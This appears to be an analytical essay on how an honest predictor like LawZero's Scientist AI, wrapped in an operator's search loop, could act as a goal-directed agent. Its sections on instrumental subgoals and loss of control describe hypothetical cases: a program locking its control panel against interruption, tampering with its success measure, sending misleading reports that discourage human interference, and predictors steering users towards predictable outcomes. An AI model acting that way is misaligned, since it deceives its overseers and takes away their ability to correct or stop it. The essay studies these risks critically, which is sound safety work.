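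None of the operator's queries violates the symmetry. When the marker is at 9, publishing 3/4 gives it a 3/4 chance of moving to 10 on the next step, and when it is at −9, publishing 1/4 gives it a 3/4 chance of moving to −10. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat these two cases alike, so it is equally useful to another operator who prefers −10. The preference for 10 comes from the operator, and a requirement on the predictor's training cannot remove it.

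In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, and a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour any position. The operator can still steer the marker as before by looking where it is and including its position in her queries.

### Whether instrumental subgoals return

Many AI safety researchers expect goal-directed systems to seek money, influence and their own continued operation as instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that even innocuous goals could lead an agent to preserve itself and seek power, and this is one of their main reasons for building a predictor without goals. The composite agent has a goal, so the same worry applies to it.

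Suppose that in any week there is a 0.02 probability that the grower's family switches the program off and forgets to switch it on again. The crop reaches its target with probability 0.5 if the program runs all season and 0.2 if someone interrupts it. Over ten weeks the chance of no interruption is 0.98^10, or about 0.817, so the overall chance of success is 0.817 × 0.5 + 0.183 × 0.2, or about 0.445. Locking the control panel would prevent interruptions but use some of the heating budget, so the chance of success would be 0.49. An honest predictor outputs both figures, and argmax selects locking the panel because its figure is higher.

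With the same figures but a goal only one week away, leaving the panel open would score 0.494, and the program would not use the lock. A longer plan leaves more time for something to interrupt it, so preventing interruptions is worth more. Kenton and colleagues find a similar dependence in a model where a human can override an agent's decisions. In that model, the agent generally makes a mistake if it ignores what it knows about how the overriding works.

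For similar reasons, the search may favour a cash reserve, a second water supply or a paid-up subscription to the predictor. Although the predictor has no stake in its own survival, the composite agent may still protect it, because losing access to its forecasts would make success less likely.

These subgoals can return only if the list of candidate actions includes them. A program that chooses among 50 combinations of temperature, watering and lighting cannot lock anything. But an operator with open-ended goals will want a much longer list, and an honest predictor will give a high score to any action on it that gains useful resources.

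In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument is meant to cover harms including a dangerous concentration of resources in a single actor, possibly a third party. They reason that the system could reliably cause this only if the predictor misjudged the harm many times. This is plausible when the danger comes from the predictor. But an operator who uses accurate forecasts to accumulate resources doesn't need those errors unless the guardrail would otherwise stop her.

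### Can the operator lose control?

The lock on the panel might also keep out the grower herself. The 2025 paper describes several ways people could lose control of an AI agent, and some apply to the composite agent more than others do.

Goal misspecification, where the stated goal leaves out something that people care about, still applies in full, since G does not include the grower keeping control. Goal misgeneralisation is less of a problem. It happens when an agent learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour later. The grower's program has no learned goal, although the predictor may interpret her words differently from what she meant.

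Reward tampering, where an agent takes over the mechanism that rewards it, depends on how G is worded. Putting bricks on the scales doesn't help if G is that the crop weighs more than 50 tonnes. But if G is that the scales record more than 50 tonnes, adding bricks may well be the best plan, and an honest predictor will give that plan a high score.

The composite agent could also deceive its operator. Suppose the program sends the grower a weekly report and scores several wordings by their predicted effect on G. A wording that discourages her from interfering may score highest even if it is misleading. The predictor would still have been honest, since it correctly forecast the misleading report's effect.

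The operator has a defence that the owner of a deceptive agent lacks. Before carrying out a plan, she can ask the predictor whether it would leave her able to stop the program. She can also write her continued control into G, or require her own approval for every action. An operator who takes these precautions seems much less likely to lose control than the owner of an agent with hidden goals.

But not every operator will want to take them. Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that some people might deliberately deploy self-preserving AI because they underestimate the risk, consider it worth taking for profit or malicious ends, or want superintelligent machines to replace humanity. Such a person could start the loop and give up control on purpose. A provider hosting the predictor could still stop the forecasts by cutting off access, but there may be no equally simple way to stop them if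 the operator has her own copy.

### The older dispute over tools and oracles

Researchers argued about much of this before the Scientist AI existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result, along with alternatives and likely side effects. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought tools might be much safer, and he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, for neglecting them.

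Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that displaying a plan gives little protection if the plan is too complicated for a person to check. A driver can easily judge a route, but a very capable machine's plan could have many consequences that its user would never think to ask about. The machine would have to work out which ones mattered to her, and to do that it would need much of the same understanding of human values as a safe agent.

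In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected oracles, which are systems that only answer questions, to be easier to confine than systems that act. But he warned that a powerful search could produce a solution its users never intended. He also noted that an oracle could give its operator enormous power and would offer only limited protection against foolish use.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the Scientist AI. According to the 2026 paper, earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas LawZero wants to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences. LawZero's Predictor also evaluates statements rather than searching for plans. But the grower's program does search for them, so the problems Yudkowsky and Bostrom described can reappear there. Bostrom's concern about the operator's power is as serious as before,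 and perhaps more so, because answers she can trust are more useful to her.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubted that AI tools would remain tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argued that people who let their systems act would outcompete people whose systems waited for human decisions. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they could choose which data to collect and what to compute next. The first argument applies to the grower, who saves herself thousands of comparisons by automating the loop.

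In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to a version of the second argument. They let code outside the Predictor run searches and simulations if the results are used only as information for the current query. If a learned component chooses which tools to call, it should be rewarded for making predictions more accurate, not for its effects on the world. An outside operator can ignore this condition and collect whatever information best serves her goal. But she may not be able to retrain the predictor on what she finds, so her composite agent may lack some of the advantages Gwern expected agents to have.

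### Maps, libraries and audited code

A defender of the Scientist AI could reply that the same argument would also count against every map and library, since any source of accurate information can help someone with a bad aim. A burglar can plan a route with a street map, and a poisoner can read a chemistry book. This is a fair point against anyone who treats the possibility of misuse as a defect peculiar to honest predictors.

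But these tools do different amounts of the planning. When a road closes, a traveller with a printed map has to find another route. The grower's program replans by itself, possibly while she is asleep. Developers want the Scientist AI to predict the results of actions that nobody has tried, whereas a library mostly contains answers to questions that people have already studied. The more planning a product can do, the less its user has to understand. That is a reason to be more careful about who can use a predictor than about who can buy a map, even if the two differ only in degree.

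Whether the goal moves to the operator also affects who is responsible. If an ordinary AI agent causes harm, its owner may be able to say that the agent pursued a goal nobody gave it. A malicious operator has no such excuse, because she wrote G herself. A careless operator may not have intended the program to lock the panel, but she chose the goal and the list of actions, and she let the program run unsupervised. The provider supplied most of the planning ability but not the goal. It could hardly claim to be surprised by the misuse, since LawZero's own researchers have warned about it.

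Bengio and colleagues could answer that auditable code at least makes the goal visible, whereas an ordinary agent's goal may be hidden in the learned weights of a neural network. This is a substantial improvement if the operator submits to an audit, because an auditor could read G and the list of actions, then use the predictor to forecast the results of the highest-scoring plans.

The auditor would have to look at more than the code, though, because the code may not contain the goal if the user types it in while the program is running. A malicious operator can also keep her program secret or, for a small search, compare the answers on paper. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out the conditions that every acceptable scaffold must satisfy. A provider can apply their audit rule to the scaffolds it runs itself. To apply it to an outside operator's scaffold, the provider would have to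 make an audit a condition of access and be able to check that the operator complied.

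## How well honest forecasts hold up when actions are selected by them

Every forecast contains some error, and a program that picks the highest of many forecasts tends to pick one that is too high. The grower's program has so far used the predictor's numbers uncorrected, so the crop will tend to do worse than forecast.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) studied and named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Decision analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that even if the estimates are right on average, the recommended option can be expected to turn out worse than its estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and usually both contribute. They suggested that such disappointments may have made decision makers sceptical of decision analysis.

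The size of the effect depends on how close the options are in true value. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. If neighbouring options differ in true value by 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they differ by 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper understated the effect because of a simulation error, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

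The disappointment grows with the number of options. Suppose the grower has estimates for 1,000 settings. The true effects on her crop are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 tonne, and the estimates have independent errors with the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41 tonnes. The largest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so her best estimate averages about 4.6 tonnes. Since true effects and errors are equally spread out, each contributes half of that on average, and the crop gains only about 2.3 tonnes. That is still a good result, because she would gain nothing on average from a random setting and 3.2 tonnes if she knew the true effects.

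### Why an honest posterior escapes it

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. For normal distributions, this means multiplying each estimate by the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) Here the factor is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The best of the 1,000 adjusted estimates averages 2.3 tonnes, which is what the grower gets on average.

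This holds even without the bell curve. An exact posterior calculates every answer from the same training data and grower's notes, which also determine which setting will come first. Learning that 16 degrees came first therefore adds no information, and the posterior's probability for 16 degrees needs no correction.

Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so in this example honesty only makes the grower's expectations more realistic. It improves her choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 500 of the settings are well studied, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes, and the other 500 are poorly studied, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The highest raw estimate nearly always belongs to a poorly studied setting. It averages about 6.8 tonnes, but the crop gains only 1.4 tonnes on average. The posterior multiplies the estimates for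 poorly studied settings by 0.2 and those for well-studied settings by 0.8. The highest posterior estimate therefore usually belongs to a well-studied setting, and the crop gains 2.7 tonnes on average.

Making the predictor more honest therefore also makes it a better planning core. The developers want a predictor that doesn't mistake ignorance for evidence because such a predictor is safer, but in this example the same property doubles the grower's gain, and it would do the same for an operator who wanted the crop to fail.

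The correction is only as good as its assumptions. If the true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.5 tonnes but the predictor assumed 1, it would still halve the estimates. The setting it ranked best would have a predicted effect of 1.8 tonnes but a true effect of 0.7. Some methods can detect this mistake by estimating the spread of true effects from the options themselves. Here the raw estimates would have a standard deviation of 1.12, while the predictor's assumption implies 1.41. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler, and a paper the statistician co-wrote a year later, both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the spread in this way.

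### Rare errors and thorough searches

A real predictor only approximates the posterior, and its rare mistakes matter more to a user who sends thousands of queries and acts only on the highest answer than to one who asks a few questions. The accuracy that Bengio and colleagues expect in the 2026 paper concerns the share of bad answers among typical queries, so it doesn't establish how reliable the highest of thousands of answers would be.

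Suppose one query in 100,000 gets the answer 0.99 when the posterior probability is 0.2. Someone who asks ten questions a day will see such an error about once every 27 years. The grower's program sends 45,500 queries in a season of weekly replanning, so if the errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one. If no sound plan scores above 0.6, the program will pick the plan with the erroneous score as soon as it finds one.

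Bengio and colleagues suggest making decisions with a margin. If the Predictor is within 0.05 of the posterior on all but one query in a thousand, an answer above 0.65 nearly always means that the posterior is above 0.6. But a search of 9,050 queries should contain about nine exceptions, and those where the Predictor's answer is too high will tend to rank near the top. The margin therefore protects someone checking a single plan much better than someone picking the best of thousands.

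The operator's queries may also be unlike the cases in the model's training data, which machine learning researchers call distribution shift. Search can cause this, because a program that looks for better plans than people normally use will generate plans that people have rarely tried. There is less evidence about what more original plans would do.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot planner that learned to move a cube in simulation by practising inside a fixed world model. In some failed attempts the gripper missed the cube, but the world model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The planner had learned plans that relied on these errors. Better search would not have helped, because the plans were good according to the model. The researchers instead collected the failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the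 planner. Success on the harder tests rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another. They ran two rounds and reported the one that did better on validation data, and they say it is unclear when the problem will return.

An operator who can only send queries cannot retrain a hosted predictor this way, but she can stay close to familiar actions. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026), which helps a robot recover when its usual policy goes wrong, searches near the action the policy would have taken. This reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it, and it limits what the search can discover. The grower would be safer trying only temperatures within a degree of her usual one, but she might miss a much better setting.

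She can also add her own failures to her notes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses this method for AI research. A fixed language model reads records of past experiments and predicts how newly proposed ones will turn out. The researchers run a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and add the results to the records for the model to use in its next predictions. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it tests the forecasts that the optimizer's curse is most likely to have inflated. The method works best when experiments are quick and cheap, but the grower gets only one harvest a season.

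### Telling a sound plan from a fragile one

A plan's overall probability of success doesn't show how much the plan depends on an uncertain theory. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.60 whichever of two theories about a plant disease is true, while plan B succeeds with probability 0.95 under the first theory and 0.05 under the second. If the predictor gives the first theory a probability of 0.7, plan B scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so an agent that selects the highest-scoring plan will choose B.

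Plan B is the better choice if the first theory's probability is 0.7, but plan A is better if it is below about 0.61, so a modest error in that number reverses the decision. The grower can find this out by repeating the query with each theory added as an assumption. The Scientist AI could make this easier, because Bengio and colleagues want it to be able to return the intermediate statements behind an answer along with the number, so she would know which assumptions to test. Her program could pick the plan with the highest probability under the least favourable plausible theory, or rule out any plan that depends heavily on one uncertain claim.

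Users of less honest models need other signs that a prediction may be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, recommends training several models and comparing their predictions. Disagreement may mean that the models are extrapolating beyond their data. The operator of a single hosted predictor could instead word the same query in several ways and compare the answers. An isolated error would probably be absent from some of them, but rewording would not reveal a mistake that the predictor makes consistently or a gap in the data that it fails to recognise.

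### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also go wrong because people act on them, a problem known as performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No prediction for these patients can be accurate, because any prediction above 70 per cent gets them the care, which lowers their chance of dying to 20 per cent, while a prediction of 70 per cent or less leaves it at 90 per cent.

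Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)), where Q is the Predictor's own estimate and Q̃ is the released prediction. The released forecast q has to equal the Predictor's forecast given that the system releases q. When no such q exists, as in the hospital case, the scaffold can release a value that comes as close as possible to satisfying the equation.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action mostly avoids the difficulty. The hospital can ask for the chance of death with and without extra care, get answers of 20 and 90 per cent, and choose the care. Both forecasts remain correct whichever option it picks. The grower's program already asks questions of this form, so her choice does not make the forecasts wrong.

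Hudson points out that such queries create a new problem if training rewards the predictor for accuracy on whichever action people then take. In a hypothetical case from Othman and Sandholm (2010), the first of two actions leads to the desired outcome half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If the predictor is honest, the user picks the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action a 20 per cent chance of success, the user picks the second and never discovers the lie, because the first is not tried. The second action's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score improves to −0.56.

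Othman and Sandholm proved that when there is one predictor and the user always takes the action that looks best, every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike has this problem. Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each on how much more accurate it is than the others. A predictor then gains no advantage by steering the user towards a more predictable action, because this helps the others just as much. In a toy environment, training on this objective improved the accuracy of the predictions and the results of the user's choices, and could remove manipulation a model had already learned.

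In the Scientist AI, consequence-invariance removes this incentive from training. This protects the grower's search as well as the public, because a predictor that quietly steered her towards predictable crops would be a poor planning core. Some pressure towards manipulation could remain outside training. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways manipulative predictors might arise unintentionally. If customers kept moving to the supplier whose past forecasts had come true most often, the market could favour such predictors even if no developer trained for them.

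Other people can still upset the grower's forecasts. If hundreds of growers ask the same predictor when to sell their tomatoes, and all choose the week with the highest forecast price, the price will fall that week. A good forecast has to allow for what the other growers will do, including what they will do after consulting the predictor. An operator with opponents has the same problem, because her opponents may change their plans in response to hers.

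### Robots that plan by prediction

The best-documented experiments on planning with learned predictors come from robotics. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video, mostly by hiding parts of each video and having the model predict what was missing. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene. The recordings included failures and had no task or reward labels.

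They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The robot received a picture of the desired result. Before each movement, the planner used the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted result looked most like the picture. They mainly compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements. They had trained Octo further on the full version of the same robot dataset. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task.

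| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) | Octo (imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This comparison roughly contrasts scoring actions with copying what an agent would do, and scoring did clearly better on most tasks that involved handling an object. But the two models differ in other ways too, and the percentages are noisy because they come from ten trials. V-JEPA 2-AC also had some help. People supplied pictures of two intermediate stages for the last two tasks, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones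 were relatively unlike the training data.

In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also compared their predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, with Cosmos, a video-generating model that they adapted to forecast the effects of actions. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, so picking up and placing an object would have taken more than an hour, and it never succeeded at that task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action while considering ten times as many candidates in each round of the search, and it succeeded with the cup in 80 per cent of trials and with the box in 50 per cent. A model that generates realistic video is of little use as a planning core if its forecasts take too long to search with.

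### Language models as simulators

A predictor of statements is more like a language model than a robot's world model. In 2023, Hao et al. treated a language model's reasoning as planning with an internal world model. Gu et al. and Chae et al. then applied the idea to web agents, which are programs that use websites on a person's behalf. According to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), such work shows that predicting an agent's next observation can improve its decisions.

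More recent simulators cover a wider range of software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that takes the history of a session and the agent's next action, then predicts what the computer would return. It covers seven domains, including web pages, phone apps and programming. If an agent is about to run a program that needs too much memory, for example, the model has to infer from the code that the program will crash, and then write the error message. An agent can use such a simulator to try out several actions before choosing one, or to check an action it has already chosen. In the first case, the agent faces the same trade-off as the grower between a short-sighted search that takes little computation and a deeper one that takes more, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes.

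*World Reasoning Arena* (2026) tests world models in a loop much like the grower's. One model proposes actions, the world model simulates their results, and the first model picks the action whose result comes closest to the goal. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports the failure named in its title, and concentrates on when agents decide to consult the simulator and how they interpret its predictions. The grower's program consults the predictor about every candidate action and interprets the answers by sorting them, so this weakness may matter less for an operator who writes a simple loop.

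### Errors over long plans

Most world models forecast a long plan one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors can build up. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any existing error by at most L, the total error after H steps is at most ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). If ε is 0.01 and L is 1.2, this bound is about 0.26 after 10 steps and 1.9 after 20. If L is 0.9, the system dampens disturbances, as a heated greenhouse does when its temperature drifts back to the set point, and the error never exceeds 0.1 however long the plan is.

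The search makes this worse by favouring plans whose errors add up to make them look better than they are. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this "hallucinating value", a term from earlier work. It recommends returning regularly to observed evidence, as the grower does by replanning each week, instead of trusting one long forecast.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that long plans can fail badly even in a very simple world. He reproduced a world model called LeWorldModel in a simulation where a dot has to move between two rooms through a door. His version reached 94 per cent of goals 25 frames ahead but only 26 per cent of goals 100 frames ahead, although it had three times as many steps to reach the more distant goals. The original developers' version fell from 84 to 14 per cent.

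Singh also compared three trained versions whose single-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. On nearby goals, the more accurate versions did better. On distant goals, the two most accurate versions finished farther from the goal than random movement did, and the least accurate version was by far the best planner. Singh worked alone in one toy environment and trained each version only once, so the exact reversal may not recur elsewhere. The result is still a reason not to judge a planning core by its accuracy over short periods.

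The Scientist AI would not necessarily suffer from this build-up, because the grower can ask directly about the harvest without having the predictor describe every day before it. But whereas a flawed world model may mislead the operator about a long-range plan, honest long-range forecasts give her little basis for choosing one. The further away the outcome is, the more unpredictable events can affect it, and the closer together the forecasts for different actions become. Suppose two actions differ by 0.4 in their chance of success next month, and each additional month halves the difference. Ten months later the difference is about 0.0004, and an error of 0.001 can decide which action wins.

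### How much depends on forecasting skill

The value of a search depends on the correlation ρ between the forecast effects of actions and their true effects, which is 0 for useless forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. If forecast and true effects are jointly normal, the average gain from picking the action with the highest forecast is ρ times the gain from perfect knowledge. The table gives this gain in standard deviations of the true effects.

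| Correlation ρ | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

Raising the correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.3 to 0.7 helps slightly more than searching through 20,000 times as many candidates. The calculation also overstates the benefit of large searches, because it assumes that forecasts are as accurate for extraordinary plans as for ordinary ones. An operator with a mediocre predictor can't make up for it just by sending more queries.

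Forecasting skill varies greatly by subject. In 2026 AI researchers were already using language models to choose between proposed experiments in their own field, as in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. That paper compares its method with another from the same year, which uses a model's predicted results as training rewards and rescales them at every step to match real ones. Because rescaling preserves the order of the predictions, it can correct a model that is too optimistic in general but not one that ranks the wrong experiment first. Both methods rely on a steady supply of real results to keep the forecasts useful.

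Computer experiments are a favourable case, because researchers can repeat them and often learn the result quickly. Elections, markets and negotiations happen once, the people involved react to each other, and the outcome may take years. The experiments with robot arms, software and AI research do not measure how well a predictor would forecast such events. An operator with broad aims would depend most on those forecasts and would have few results of her own to correct them with.

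## Separate models that propose the actions

The grower could take her candidate actions from her control panel, but an operator who wants to rescue a failing business or win over a town council needs a proposer that can come up with plans, because the Scientist AI's Predictor only scores statements it is given.

Restricting the predictor to scoring plans, without proposing any, has some benefits. A predictor with a hidden flaw can score its users' plans wrongly, but it can't propose its own. Someone with a harmful goal and no idea how to achieve it also gets less help than she would from a chatbot willing to write her a plan, but only until she finds another source of ideas.

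### Where the candidates come from

Experienced people propose good plans, but slowly. Someone who has run greenhouses for twenty years might think of a dozen plans in an afternoon, most of them worth scoring. A random generator produces thousands of candidates a second, but nearly all are bad. It can still be useful if every combination of choices makes a valid plan. There are about 9.8 × 10^16 ways to run the greenhouse for ten weeks, but if one schedule in a thousand reaches the target, a few thousand random schedules will very probably include one that does. Random generation is hopeless for plans written in words, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, and almost all of them are gibberish.

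A language model is nearly as fast and makes far better suggestions. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no provider can see or refuse the requests.

The Scientist AI also contains a possible proposer, the Explainer. It suggests causes rather than actions, but an operator can turn those causes into a plan. If the Explainer suggests that a harvest was good because the nights were warm, a grower can plan to heat the greenhouse at night. In principle the Predictor could write plans too, through the next-word construction in the 2026 paper. With one query for each of 50,000 possible next words, a 200-word plan would take ten million queries, so a separate language model would be a much better choice.

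### How many proposals a search needs

Let p be the share of a proposer's suggestions that would work. If the suggestions are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is (1 − p)^N. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, this must be no more than 0.05, so the operator needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. That comes to 2,995 proposals if p is 0.001, 59 if p is 0.05 and 14 if p is 0.2. A handy approximation for small p is 3/p. Since the predictor has to score each proposal, a better proposer replaces queries. An operator who switches from the weakest of these three proposers to the middle one saves 2,936 of them.

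A proposer can also improve during the search if it receives the scores. Suppose a plan works only if it contains two good ideas, and each proposal has an independent 0.05 chance of containing each one. The chance of getting both at once is 0.0025, so the operator needs 1,197 proposals for a 95 per cent chance of finding a plan that works. But if one good idea noticeably raises a plan's score, she can look for the first idea, keep it, and then look for the second. With 72 proposals for each stage, she has the same chance of success with only 144 in total. She can do this because the predictor gives graded scores. If it only gave a yes or no on whether the whole plan works, she couldn't tell when she had found the first idea.

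The formula is too optimistic when tasks differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 128 mathematics problems. On average, the model solved a problem in 27 per cent of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96 per cent of them. The measured figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. An operator whose goal resembles one of those 44 would gain little from more attempts.

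Models tend to get stuck on the same problems, which limits how much adding another proposer helps. On 38 of the 128 problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. Mixing the two would have raised success by 5 percentage points if their failures had been independent, but Iyengar found a gain of only 1.6. A human expert might help more than a second language model would, if the expert gets stuck on different problems.

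### When the predictor makes a difference

Suppose the operator can carry out only one plan. Without a predictor she carries out the first proposal, which works with probability p. With a predictor that recognises every working plan, she can collect N proposals and will succeed if any of them works. The predictor therefore adds

1 − (1 − p)^N − p

to her chance of success. This is close to zero when p is close to 0, because there is nothing to find, and when p is close to 1, because the first proposal would have worked anyway. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at p = 1 − N^(−1/(N−1)). With 10 proposals the predictor adds most when p is about 0.23, and it raises the chance of success from 23 to 92 per cent. With 100 proposals the best case is p = 0.045, where the chance rises from 4.5 to 99 per cent. So the more queries an operator can afford, the weaker the proposer for which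 the predictor is most valuable.

Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose the predictor passes a share τ of working plans and a share f of failing ones, and the operator picks at random from the plans that pass. Iyengar proves that the operator's chance of success is then (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp is the share of plans that work and pass, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the share that pass. The last column of the table assumes that τ is 0.9 and f is 0.01.

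| Share of proposals that work | First proposal, no predictor | 100 proposals, perfect predictor | 100 proposals, fallible predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 41% |
| 5% | 5% | 99% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 99.9% |

With the fallible predictor, the chance of success can never exceed a/s, however many proposals the operator collects. If one proposal in a thousand works, this ceiling is 8.3 per cent, because far more failing plans than working ones pass. A predictor that passed only one failing plan in 10,000 would raise the ceiling to 90 per cent. An operator with a weak proposer therefore depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. Calibration would remove this dependence if it held for her proposals, since nine in ten plans with a score of 0.9 would then work, however rare working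 plans were. But a search tends to find the queries on which calibration fails.

Programming experiments fit both ends of this curve. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a better way of testing candidate programs helped little on easy problems, where success was already near its limit, and most on the hardest. At the other end, Iyengar found little to gain from using samples more cleverly on a set of competition problems, partly because none of the models ever solved most of them.

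A fallible scorer can make results worse when there is only one candidate. A coding agent in Iyengar's data repaired 32.5 per cent of a set of software faults with one attempt each. Discarding every repair that a scorer rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1 per cent, because the scorer rejected some correct repairs and there were no alternatives to replace them.

### Systems that generate and test

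AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this division of labour to mathematics and computing. It searches for programs that solve a given problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts, a language model and an evaluator. The language model alters some of the best programs found so far. The evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round. The language model gets no training on the problem itself, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so the improvement comes from repeated proposing and scoring.

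AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the best general method had taken 49 since Volker Strassen's work in 1969, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. Researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in several branches of mathematics.

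AlphaEvolve's evaluator can run each program and compute an exact score, but an operator planning actions in the outside world cannot score them this way. *SWE-World* (2026) is closer to her situation because its scorer predicts the results of software tests without running them. A coding model repaired 55.0 per cent of a standard set of software faults with one attempt at each, and 68.2 per cent when the scorer chose among eight attempts. When two older scorers chose among eight attempts from the same model, it repaired only 59.4 and 59.6 per cent. The more accurate predictions therefore roughly tripled the benefit of the extra attempts.

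A good scorer could have improved results even more on the mathematics problems in Iyengar's study. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 27 per cent of the problems correctly on a typical single attempt, but over many attempts it produced at least one correct answer to 98 per cent of them. Choosing the most common answer raised the score only to about 43 per cent, so for more than half the problems this rule missed a correct answer that the model had produced. A reliable predictor would have picked out those answers and brought the score close to 98 per cent.

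### Judging and inventing

A scorer can succeed where a proposer struggles because judging a plan is often easier than finding one. The scorer only has to work out what one plan would lead to, while the proposer has to find that plan among all the others. Factoring a number shows the same difference. Someone who looks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order has to make 23 divisions before reaching the answer, 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication.

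The Scientist AI's developers also rely on this difference. Fornasiere and colleagues compare their generator and estimator to the provers and verifiers of computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. The operator benefits in the same way, because her proposer can be biased or wrong most of the time as long as the predictor can identify its occasional good plans.

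Judging a plan is sometimes harder than proposing one. It is easy to write ten slogans for a new variety of tomato, but much harder to predict which one will sell it. If a plan is vague, the predictor also has to fill in the missing details. To score "hire a good manager and follow her advice", it would have to work out what the manager would recommend.

Sometimes the operator doesn't know how to describe success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) also found it sensitive to the scoring function. A predictor that understands ordinary language might reduce this work, but the operator still has to decide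 what she wants.

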